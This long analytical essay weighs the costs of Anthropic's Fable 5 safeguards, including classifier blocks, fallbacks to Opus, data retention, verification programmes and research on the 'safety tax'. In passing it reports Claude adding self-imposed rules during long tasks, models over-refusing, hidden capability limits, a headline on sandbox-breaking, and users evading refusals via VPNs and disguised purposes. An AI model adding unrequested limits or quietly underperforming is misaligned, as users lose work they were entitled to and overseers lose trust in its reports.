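Anthropic revised its cybersecurity filter with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. At the top of its announcement, it said the new safeguards blocked "60% fewer false positives than before". Further down, it described the same change as around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code. The second description is safer because part of the reduction came from a rule change, which let Fable 5.1 search software for vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Allowing these searches helps security engineers with legitimate work, but it doesn't mean the classifier had become more accurate, since the earlier one was right to block them under the old rules.

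The biology filter stayed as it was after the August revision. Anthropic judged that the new model was more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier, so it kept the restrictions on research biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork it produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

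These three percentages also give a rough estimate of the mix of blocks. If every block on Fable 5.1 concerned either cybersecurity or biology, about three-quarters concerned cybersecurity and a quarter biology, because $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 40 = 55$. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, and cybersecurity's true share could be anywhere from about half upwards. Still, it fits the August figures, which suggest that biology had stopped being the main cause of fallbacks.

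After both reductions, biology blocks are at 9 per cent of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09). If the launch filter blocked 60 to 100 per cent of biology questions, Fable 5.2 blocks roughly 5 to 9 per cent. The blocked questions still include most biology research.

Blocks have become rarer, but users probably lose more from each one. Fable 5.2 still hands biology questions to Opus 5, a model from July. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 24.7, so a scientist moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August may have lost little. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6, putting them about 24 and 46 points ahead of Opus 5. The test covers scientific tasks in general, and the gap on the blocked subjects could be larger or smaller. If Anthropic keeps improving Fable without updating the fallback, a count of fallbacks will increasingly understate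 what biologists lose.

Anthropic's announcements of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 gave no figure for the compute used by the wider classifiers. The January estimate of about 1 per cent was for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Fable 5 costs $10 and $50, so at list prices the same classifiers on the same traffic would add about 1.5 per cent to its cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a price cut to $8 and $40, which would raise the overhead to about 1.9 per cent. A broader filter may also run its larger second-stage classifier more often. But when a classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic may spend less on the answer than it would have without the filter, because the Opus model that answers instead costs half as much as Fable 5.

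### The hidden limits on AI research

The fallback figures leave out one safeguard that Fable 5 had at launch, because it didn't cause a fallback. This safeguard made Fable 5 less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains large models, because Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the development of competing AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, which lists changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations and lightly retraining it as possible methods. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, with no sign that the safeguard had affected it.

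Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30 per cent of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average, as AI developers might, the share would be about 3 per cent.

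Anthropic withdrew the limits on 10 June after researchers protested, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), and Edwin Arbus, who handles the company's communication with users, later called the secrecy a mistake. Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. The revised system card's change log describes a safeguard that sends such requests to an Opus model. The 0.03 per cent was therefore a forecast for a system that ran for two days at most, and is not a current figure.

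The effects of hidden limits are particularly hard to measure because users can't report a block they don't know about. Hidden limits can also do lasting damage to trust. In late 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Arbus denied this and blamed Claude's habit of sticking too closely to rules it had set itself during long tasks.

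While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic also held back the model's progress in certain skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the design of language models. This left it about as good at them as Opus 5.5. Anthropic disclosed this limit and says that related skills, such as ordinary programming, didn't suffer. The limit doesn't trigger blocks, so it doesn't appear in the figures on them. Even verified customers can't have it lifted, because Mythos 5.2 is the same model.

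### Thirty days of stored data

Most of the burdens so far fall on people who ask about a few subjects, but with Fable 5 Anthropic also introduced one that affects every business customer. The company required 30-day storage of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. Some customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and they had to give that up to use Fable 5.

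Anthropic gave two reasons for storing conversations. Some attacks are spread over many requests that look harmless individually, and nobody can find the pattern without the earlier ones. Stored conversations also help Anthropic identify and reduce false positives, so customers gave up some privacy partly so that the filter would interrupt them less. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

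How much this affected customers is unknown. It presumably made no difference to a programmer working on a public project, but a hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality may have had to do without the model. The statistics on fallbacks don't include such customers, because they never start a session.

Customers objected so strongly that Anthropic changed the rule within three months. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system developed with more than 100 customers. Automatic monitoring continues, but the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This restores privacy and moves some of the work to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention. In November the system was in private beta with companies including Bridgewater, Salesforce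 and Stripe. The 30-day rule still applied to customers who were neither using the new system nor eligible for the exception.

The rule is hardest on scientists who want to avoid the biology filter, because they need Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic also requires 30-day storage by default. On its Mythos page, Anthropic mentions an exception only for customers in its cybersecurity verification programme. Until the new system reaches it, a drug company that joins the life sciences programme may therefore have to let Anthropic store its unpublished research for 30 days to have fewer questions blocked.

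## Outside tests and reports from scientists

In June 2026 several organisations that rank AI models ran their usual tests on Claude Fable 5, and its filters blocked many of the science questions. They blocked about two-fifths of the questions on a graduate science exam but hardly changed the score on a set of business tasks. Scientists have also complained in public, though their accounts can't show how common the blocks were or what research they delayed. In some of the cases Anthropic has described, it isn't clear that the block was a mistake.

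### Exams with and without an older model's help

Most testers reach a model through the API, which developers use to build it into their own software. On Fable 5, a flagged question sent through the API got a refusal unless the tester had turned on the option to retry it with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains, testers had to decide whether to count Opus's answers towards Fable's score or mark every refusal as a failure.

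| Test | Content | Share refused or passed to Opus | Score including Opus's answers | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% | 64.9 | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many subjects | 9% | 53% | |
| Vals Index | Economically useful tasks | | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 38–44% (calculated) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
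| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with many steps | About 35% | 22.0% | |

The testing company Vals AI scored GPQA Diamond with and without Opus's answers to the questions that the filters blocked. The difference between the two scores shows that Opus answered 37.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Fable answered 55.6 per cent correctly by itself, so the filters blocked at most the other 44.4 per cent. They therefore blocked between 38 and 44 per cent of the questions.

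Biology makes up about a tenth of this exam, so most of the refused questions must have come from chemistry or physics. Biology and chemistry together make up a little under three-fifths of the exam. If the filters let every physics question through, they blocked at least two-thirds of the biology and chemistry questions. By comparison, the chemical-weapons filter of 2025 blocked 26 per cent of GPQA's chemistry questions. Anthropic had meant to block most biology and chemistry at launch, so the high rate doesn't mean the classifiers were malfunctioning.

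Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index by only 0.22 points. Someone using Fable 5 for similar tasks would hardly have noticed the filters.

Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond with fallback turned on and 94th without it. A student asking exam-style questions in Anthropic's own apps lost little, because Opus got at least 84 per cent of the blocked questions right. A laboratory using the API without the retry option got no answer to about two in five exam-style questions. The exam can't measure how much worse Opus does on difficult research, because Opus can already answer most of its questions.

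Agents' Last Exam, which sets longer tasks, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them. The classifiers flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and Opus took over partway through. The subjects of the tasks may explain part of this high share, but each step of a long task also gives the classifiers another chance to fire. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of being flagged, about 35 per cent of 43-step tasks would be flagged at least once.

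Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus was 17.6 per cent. This gap of 5.2 points may overstate or understate what users lost, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. Measuring the loss accurately would require running the same tasks with and without the filters, and outside testers had no access to Mythos 5. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. If 35 per cent of tasks had gone to Opus, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0 per cent, a point lower than the testers reported.

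These testers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log and not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. A scientist who analyses data this way would have to do the same before stating in a paper which model produced a result.

The ARC Prize Foundation, known for its abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions under the 30-day storage rule.

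All these tests predate the August revision, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, so their refusal rates apply to a filter that Anthropic has since replaced.

### What scientists object to

Scientists began to complain as soon as Fable 5 came out. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the safeguards in a social media post quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." He was writing about people who develop AI for medicine, so his complaint seems to cover the hidden limits on AI research as well as the biology filter. Anthropic pointed to its 95 per cent average, but that figure covers all subjects and doesn't show how the safeguards affect cancer research.

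An anonymous biologist made a longer case in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest essay on Cremieux's blog. The essay is mainly about regulation. The biologist fears that Anthropic's warnings will lead governments to impose harsh rules on biotechnology and on AI models for laboratory science, which would slow the discovery of new treatments.

The biologist imagines, for example, a rule that every new model must have the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch. Under that rule, people could no longer ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a model might refuse everything from someone with a past interest in biology. Anthropic in effect confirmed the point about health and coursework when it revised the filter in August. The classifiers are not known to judge people by their past interests, though they do read the earlier turns of a conversation,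 so a question about viruses can affect what happens to the next one.

The biologist also argues that all technology is dual-use, and that anyone who wants to restrict a new one must first show that it is unusually dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and proposed regulating it the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates flying. The biologist replies that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than the United States, yet misuse of medicines is not a major cause of death there, and that US aviation stayed safe after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. The biologist adds that people remember the rules that lasted and mostly forget those that didn't, such as the US government's classification of cryptography as a munition.

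The airline example is weak, because the 1978 law deregulated fares and routes but left safety certification in place. The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5 without concluding that the underlying model had crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

The biologist spends much of the essay on how biology advances, and thinks slow experiments limit it more than a shortage of ideas does. There may be a perfect drug for some disease among the roughly $10^{60}$ possible drug-like molecules, but even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find it efficiently by reasoning alone. Companies that pay $100 million for a late-stage trial have probably already chosen the dose well, so a model that chooses doses better would add little. The biologist concludes that Anthropic doesn't understand the field well enough to judge its dangers.

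If laboratory work is the bottleneck, Claude adds less to a weapons programme, but a blocked answer also hinders a drug researcher less. The biologist nevertheless says AI models could greatly speed up the development of new therapies. Both claims could be true if small gains for thousands of legitimate laboratories add up to more than a small gain for one attacker. That depends on how large the gains are and how much harm one attacker could do, and general reasoning about biology can't establish either.

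In its August announcement, Anthropic answered the general complaint without naming the essay. It admitted that it had knowingly frustrated biologists, but said that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It also said that US intelligence agencies, in their 2026 threat assessment, found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

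This at least answers the demand for evidence directly. It also bears on the biologist's point that Chinese models would make any restriction pointless in under a year. But Anthropic was summarising its own assessments, which readers of the announcement can't check. The claim about "anywhere else" will also stop being true once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

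Complaints like these can't show how common the problem is. People whose work is interrupted by a filter are more likely to write about it than people who never encounter one, and we don't know how many scientists are in either group. Lost research is even harder to measure, because a count of fallbacks doesn't show whether a scientist got a good enough answer from Opus, found it elsewhere or dropped the idea. To measure how much the filter hindered research, someone would have to follow similar laboratories with and without it for months.

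### When a block is not clearly a mistake

Anthropic defines a false positive as a case where a classifier flags content outside its scope, and for Fable 5 that scope includes dual-use research. If a vaccine developer asks how to grow a dangerous virus and the question goes to Opus, Anthropic counts that as a correct block, but the developer, who has a legitimate purpose, will call it a false positive.

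The two counts can differ widely. Suppose the classifier flags 100 questions from virologists. One comes from someone planning a weapon, 59 concern legitimate but dual-use research, and 40 are plainly harmless. There are 40 false positives by Anthropic's definition, but 99 if we go by the purpose of the person asking.

The second count is a better measure of the burden on science, but it requires knowing what people intend, which Anthropic often can't determine even when it investigates. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology.

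One of them is the chikungunya grant application, which a classifier flagged in May 2026. It proposed gain-of-function research, which the report, as quoted by WDBO, describes as genetically altering an organism to create a new or enhanced property. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

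Anthropic banned accounts connected with the five cases. But it does not allege that the researchers meant to cause harm, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

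A classifier that reads only the text of requests would have missed much of what made the researchers look suspicious. According to NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in every case that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a banned country, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. A hidden location is weak evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in China, Iran or Russia can't use Claude without hiding it. Anthropic also said that the researchers had disguised the purpose of their work, which is more suspicious, although a legitimate scientist tired of refusals might do it too.

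The other cases included research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, on orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) and on the automated design of toxic peptides found in venom. The venom case looks much like the work that led to captopril, a blood-pressure drug that Anthropic cites as an example of beneficial research on dangerous substances.

Some of Anthropic's countermeasures can affect legitimate scientists without raising refusal rates. Leong reports that the company restricted suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests from a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. If Anthropic cut off such a platform, researchers who had done nothing suspicious would lose access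 too.

The cases provide little evidence about how well Fable 5's broad filter works, because they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the chikungunya request came before Fable 5's release. Even the older safeguards produced blocks that nobody can confidently call right or wrong. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. The broad filter may have deterred people, but people had also had little time to use these models, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

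Anthropic chose the cases in the report because they were notable and novel, so they don't fairly represent the scientists it blocks. The biology findings also "met some skepticism", according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters article in Business Standard. Without names or institutions, outsiders have little basis for judging who is right.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

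Anthropic has started to check who is asking as well as what they ask. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology, though Anthropic does not say that it removes them.

For between three and five months, most biologists could not even request access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while the public version sent their research questions to Opus. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and promised a broader access programme soon (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). At the beginning of September, Anthropic said that it had set up a biology programme in partnership with the US government and would open enrolment shortly. R&D World reported at about the same time that the programme was by invitation only, for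 selected US organisations. By 9 November, according to Anthropic, any organisation "pursuing beneficial applications" in biomedical research could apply.

Little is known about who gets access. On its Mythos page, Anthropic describes the participants only as "vetted" life scientists and "a set of vetted organizations". It doesn't say there what the vetting involves, how long it takes or how many have passed. In its announcement of 9 November, Anthropic invites organisations to apply, so a student or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify. Applicants have to fill in a form, and the 30-day storage rule applies by default to those who use Mythos. A scientist in a small laboratory would probably have to do the paperwork herself, while a large drug company can give it to its legal department.

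For some work, looser safeguards on an Opus model may be nearly as useful as access to Mythos. In Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 per cent. A verified laboratory could get most of the benefit of Mythos for this work from Opus, provided the programme's safeguards allow protein design.

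Anthropic also has its own interests in the field it is vetting. Its protein designers were already using Mythos 5 when the public got Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. According to the Reuters article, the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, plans its own drug programmes and reportedly bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, and Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, has said the company will do early-stage work in areas that traditional drug companies find financially unattractive. That should limit competition with large firms, but a small company or university group working on a rare disease could still have to ask a competitor for access.

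## Claims that safety work pays for itself, compared with these costs

People who work on AI sometimes argue that safety pays for itself. They can mean that safety training makes a model more capable, that a safe model wins customers, that safeguards let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back, or that safety research makes the safeguards cheaper. Some evidence supports each claim, but none of it shows that Anthropic's filters bring in more than they cost. Whether they do depends mostly on what Anthropic would have done without them and how much harm they prevent, and nobody has measured either.

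### Does safety training make models more capable?

Much of the optimism goes back to two early Anthropic papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) started with a very light method, tested on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers put 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the user's text, so that the model would continue in the same manner. With this prompt, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code, but small models wrote worse code. Scores also fell slightly on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers warned that stronger methods might reduce performance more.

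Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported on a much stronger method. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply when they wanted help with a task, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers trained a second model, the preference model, to predict which replies were helpful and harmless. They then trained the language model to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

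Bai and colleagues compared their trained models with raw ones, which had only learned to continue text, on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models lost accuracy. Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters beat their raw versions when the prompt contained no worked examples and matched them when it did. The training also improved the programming scores of large models that had already learned Python, although the workers' conversations contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues called such gains alignment bonuses and answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether this training compromises a large model's abilities.

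The gains were modest, as the researchers pointed out. A raw programming model with a few code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the trained one, and the training didn't help when the prompt contained buggy code. The workers had mostly talked to models with 52 billion parameters, which may be one reason the training suited large models best.

A bigger problem is that a comparison with a raw model doesn't show how much harmlessness training reduces performance. A raw model may respond to a question by writing more questions, so training it to be helpful will raise its scores. Any loss from harmlessness training would show up in a comparison with a model trained only to be helpful, and here Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models trained on only one of these goals did much worse than chance on the other. Earlier in the project,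 many of the trained models recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers think these models had learned too much about avoiding harm because refusing is easier to learn than helping. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was milder in large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, a preference model with 13 million parameters became 7.4 per cent less accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 1.5 per cent for one with 52 billion.

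*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes versions of Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that were trained to comply with every request and had problems the ordinary versions largely lacked. Some agreed with users' delusions, and most ignored instructions to refuse harmful requests. Removing harmlessness therefore doesn't simply produce a better tool. But the researchers fixed many of the problems in models of their own by training them to have a consistent character. They also measured behaviour rather than ability, so the study doesn't show that harmlessness training makes Claude better at science or programming.

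### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, gave researchers a reason to look for the tax again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals had a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and the other, called SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

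| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with short refusals made the model almost harmless but more than erased its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. On a version of DeepSeek's model, SafeChain lowered the score on the GPQA science exam by only one point. On a third model, it lowered the score by eight points and made the answers no safer.

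These losses are large, but the training method was crude. Huang and colleagues trained only on refusals, and the run with short refusals took ten minutes on eight processors. A company would normally mix in ordinary tasks so that the model keeps its other skills.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, did mix them and got much better results. They added a training stage between a model's general pretraining and its final refinement. In this stage the model studied harmful requests and general tasks in the same format, which set out the request's goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences of answering. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.4 to 4.9 per cent, while the average score on general tests rose from 70.3 to 77.1.

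That apparent gain was again measured against a raw model. Zhao and colleagues also compared models that had all gone through a further round of training on an equal mix of safety and general examples. The 8-billion-parameter model with the extra stage then scored 78.1 on the general tests, and one without it, trained on reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 78.3. The extra stage still made the model safer, with 3.4 per cent of attacks succeeding compared with 10.5. At this size, the added safety came with almost no loss in general ability, but no gain either. A 4-billion-parameter model with the extra stage kept a clear advantage on the general tests, 74.9 to 68.1.

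When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused many more harmless questions and did worse on general tests. They got the best balance when a quarter of the training prompts were harmful.

Another approach is to correct each training step so that it doesn't damage reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, calculate one direction of change that would make the model safer, $g_s$, and another that would make it reason better, $g_r$. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety step:

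$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

The term in angle brackets is negative when the directions conflict. Suppose $g_r$ is (0, 1) and $g_s$ is (3, −2). The uncorrected safety step would move the model two units backwards in reasoning. The correction changes the step to (3, 0), which has no effect on reasoning. This holds only approximately, because the calculation ignores effects that grow with the size of the step. Sun and colleagues report that the method made models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning ability. But they train the models on reasoning tasks at the same time, so gains from those tasks could hide a loss from the safety training.

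They also define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop, so the best possible result is no tax, even if reasoning improves. Other researchers also aim for no tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to a model's earliest training data to make it better aligned, reports a "marginal effect" on general abilities and expresses hope that small changes will remove it.

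The recent work supports a weaker claim than the one from 2022. Safety training can reduce a model's performance little or not at all if the methods are good, but a great deal if they are bad.

Even a large gain from harmlessness training wouldn't offset the drawbacks of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, because Anthropic adds them to a model it has already trained. If the training made Claude 5 per cent more useful, customers would get that gain with or without a classifier. Anthropic could credit the gain to its safety work as a whole, but it would still have to pay for the classifier's compute, and the classifier would still block chemists' questions.

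### Do customers pay for safety?

Bai and colleagues, among them Dario Amodei, made an early version of the commercial argument. They expected trained models to be "more user-friendly and deployable than their raw counterparts" and saw little reason to release any other kind. Their paid workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to those of professional writers about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers cautioned that the writers' prompts were easy and that these results didn't fit well with their other rankings. The five-point difference is therefore weak evidence that people prefer a harmless model.

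*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the leading AI companies train with human feedback because they would fall behind without it, not because they worry about catastrophe. That is a good argument about training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use, but it doesn't apply to a filter that most customers never notice and that interrupts the few who do.

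Anthropic's growth doesn't show whether its safety work pays for itself, because customers may have chosen Claude for its programming skills, its price or its availability through their cloud provider. To test this properly, researchers could compare similar companies that were offered the same model with and without the filter, or ask customers who had just chosen between two suppliers why they picked one over the other. Anthropic doesn't sell an unfiltered version to the public, so its sales figures can't be used for the first comparison.

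Business customers objected to the 30-day storage of their data, which is the best evidence so far of what they think of a specific safeguard. Many of them then helped develop a replacement that keeps the automatic monitoring, so they apparently accept monitoring as long as they keep control of their data.

It is easier to work out how much business a reputation for safety would have to bring in to cover the cost of the filter. Suppose that serving Claude costs Anthropic half of what customers pay, and that the company absorbs the filter's cost. An inference overhead of 1 per cent then costs 0.5 per cent of revenue, which about 1 per cent more sales would recover. With an overhead of 23.7 per cent, sales would have to rise by about 31 per cent, because the filter would also reduce the profit on each new sale. Safety could plausibly account for 1 per cent of a company's sales, particularly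 to banks and hospitals, but 31 per cent is much harder to believe. The calculation leaves out customers who go elsewhere because the filter blocks their questions.

### Safeguards as permission to release

The earlier-release argument is the only one of the four that Anthropic has made for a particular filter. Anthropic estimates that launching Claude Fable 5 with the broad biology filter gave users access weeks or months sooner.

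The revised filter arrived about eight weeks after the launch, but the public had Fable 5 for less than six of those weeks because the US government intervened. This doesn't refute the argument, because Anthropic couldn't have foreseen the withdrawal, and a later launch might have been interrupted too.

A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic itself decides when a model is safe enough to release, so the broad filter saved users from a delay that Anthropic would otherwise have imposed. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on how dangerous Fable 5 is. If Anthropic's release rule was stricter than the danger justified, the delay was unnecessary, and users would have been better off getting the model on the same day with the old narrow filter. If the rule was right, releasing the model with the old filter would have been reckless, and every week gained is a benefit of the broad filter.

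The precautionary filter on Claude Opus 4 let Anthropic release the model before finding out whether it needed the filter. But if it didn't, a few more weeks of testing could have spared users the filter.

The value of releasing a model early also depends on competitors. If another company is about to release an equally good model, an early release can be worth a lot to Anthropic, because some customers who switch while it waits won't come back. The public gains little, because customers can use the other model instead. If that model has weaker safeguards, Anthropic's filter also prevents less harm, because attackers can switch just as easily.

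The argument also covers the broad filter only for the period before a better one was ready. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use research after August, and those blocks don't bring any release forward, so Anthropic has to justify them by the harm they prevent.

### Research that makes filters cheaper

The clearest success is the linear probe, which helped cut inference overhead from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent. Anthropic says the probe builds on its interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model.

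The company was already working on related ideas in 2022, when Bai and colleagues tried to reject harmful requests by reading a model's activations. They measured how far each request lay from a collection of ordinary ones, without showing the detector any harmful examples. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the best version picked out the harmful one about 85 per cent of the time. With ten harmful examples to learn from, it did so about 94 per cent of the time. Nearly four years passed between that experiment and the paper on the second-generation classifiers, so research of this kind can take a long time to become useful.

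Whether the research has paid off financially depends on how much traffic Anthropic filters. Suppose it cost $5 million, an invented figure. If it lowered the overhead by 22.7 percentage points, it would pay for itself once Anthropic had spent about $22 million serving filtered models. At Claude Opus 4's list prices, however, the older filter would have added less than 5 per cent, so the research would pay for itself only after at least $100 million.

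This is a return compared with the old filter, but Anthropic still uses 1 per cent more compute than it would with no filter, and gets no extra capability. One reader who replied to *The case for a negative alignment tax* similarly argued that developing safety training may improve a model, but using it always imposes a tax because the system refuses some of what users want. Another reader argued that money spent on safety is a tax whenever spending it directly on improving the model would have improved it more. By that standard, Anthropic would have to ask what its interpretability researchers could have achieved by making Claude faster.

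The essay replies that some methods invented for safety may also be the most efficient way to improve a model. The probe would count as such a method if it helped users as well as screening them, for example by warning them when Claude is about to give a wrong answer. Anthropic hasn't claimed such a benefit for the probe in its filter.

Cheaper filters can also lead to more filtering. A company has a financial reason to filter narrowly when checks cost nearly a quarter of the serving bill, but not when they cost 1 per cent. Anthropic launched its broadest filter five months after publishing the cheaper design, though it gave other reasons and nothing suggests that cost played a part. Still, lower compute costs don't protect biologists from being blocked, and could make it easier to block them.

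### A hypothetical $100 bill

A worked example can show how these gains and costs compare. Imagine a group of customers whose use of Claude costs $100 a week to serve without a filter, and assume the following:

- An average exchange costs 6.7 cents, as it did on Claude.ai at the list prices of early 2025, so $100 pays for about 1,490 exchanges.
- The first-generation filter blocks 0.38 per cent of exchanges and the second-generation filter blocks 0.05 per cent. (The older figure was for conversations, so using it here probably overstates the number of blocks.)
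- All the blocked requests are legitimate.
- Each block costs the user $10, the value of six minutes to someone who earns $100 an hour.

| Weekly cost | First-generation filter | Second-generation filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | $23.70 | $1.00 |
| Number of blocked requests | 5.7 | 0.75 |
| Value lost through blocks | $57 | $7.50 |
| Total | About $80 | About $8.50 |

In this example, the blocks cost more than the compute in both cases, even though the filters block very few requests. With the second-generation filter, this is true whenever a block costs the user more than about $1.34. Anthropic has published estimates of the compute but not of what a block costs.

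Suppose the filter lets Anthropic release a new model eight weeks early, and the new model is worth $20 a week more to these customers than their current one. The result depends on what would have happened without the filter.

| Eight weeks with the second-generation filter | Compared with holding the model back | Compared with releasing it unfiltered on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from earlier release | +$160 | $0 |
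| Extra compute | −$8 | −$8 |
| Value lost through blocks | −$60 | −$60 |
| Total, leaving out misuse | +$92 | −$68 |
| Risk of misuse | Higher | Lower |

The total changes from a gain to a loss between the two columns, even though the filter, its cost and its users are the same, because Anthropic and its critics compare early release with the filter to different alternatives. Anthropic compares it with holding the model back, while its critics compare it with releasing the model without the filter. The number of weeks doesn't affect which side is right, because the gains and the costs both grow with each week. Costs after the eight weeks can be left out because the filter would run from then on even if the release were delayed.

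The last row matters as much as the total, because releasing the model early with an imperfect filter adds some risk compared with holding it back. Anthropic can't claim both the $160 and the harm the filter prevents, since the $160 counts as a gain only if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back, and the filter prevents harm only if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model unprotected.

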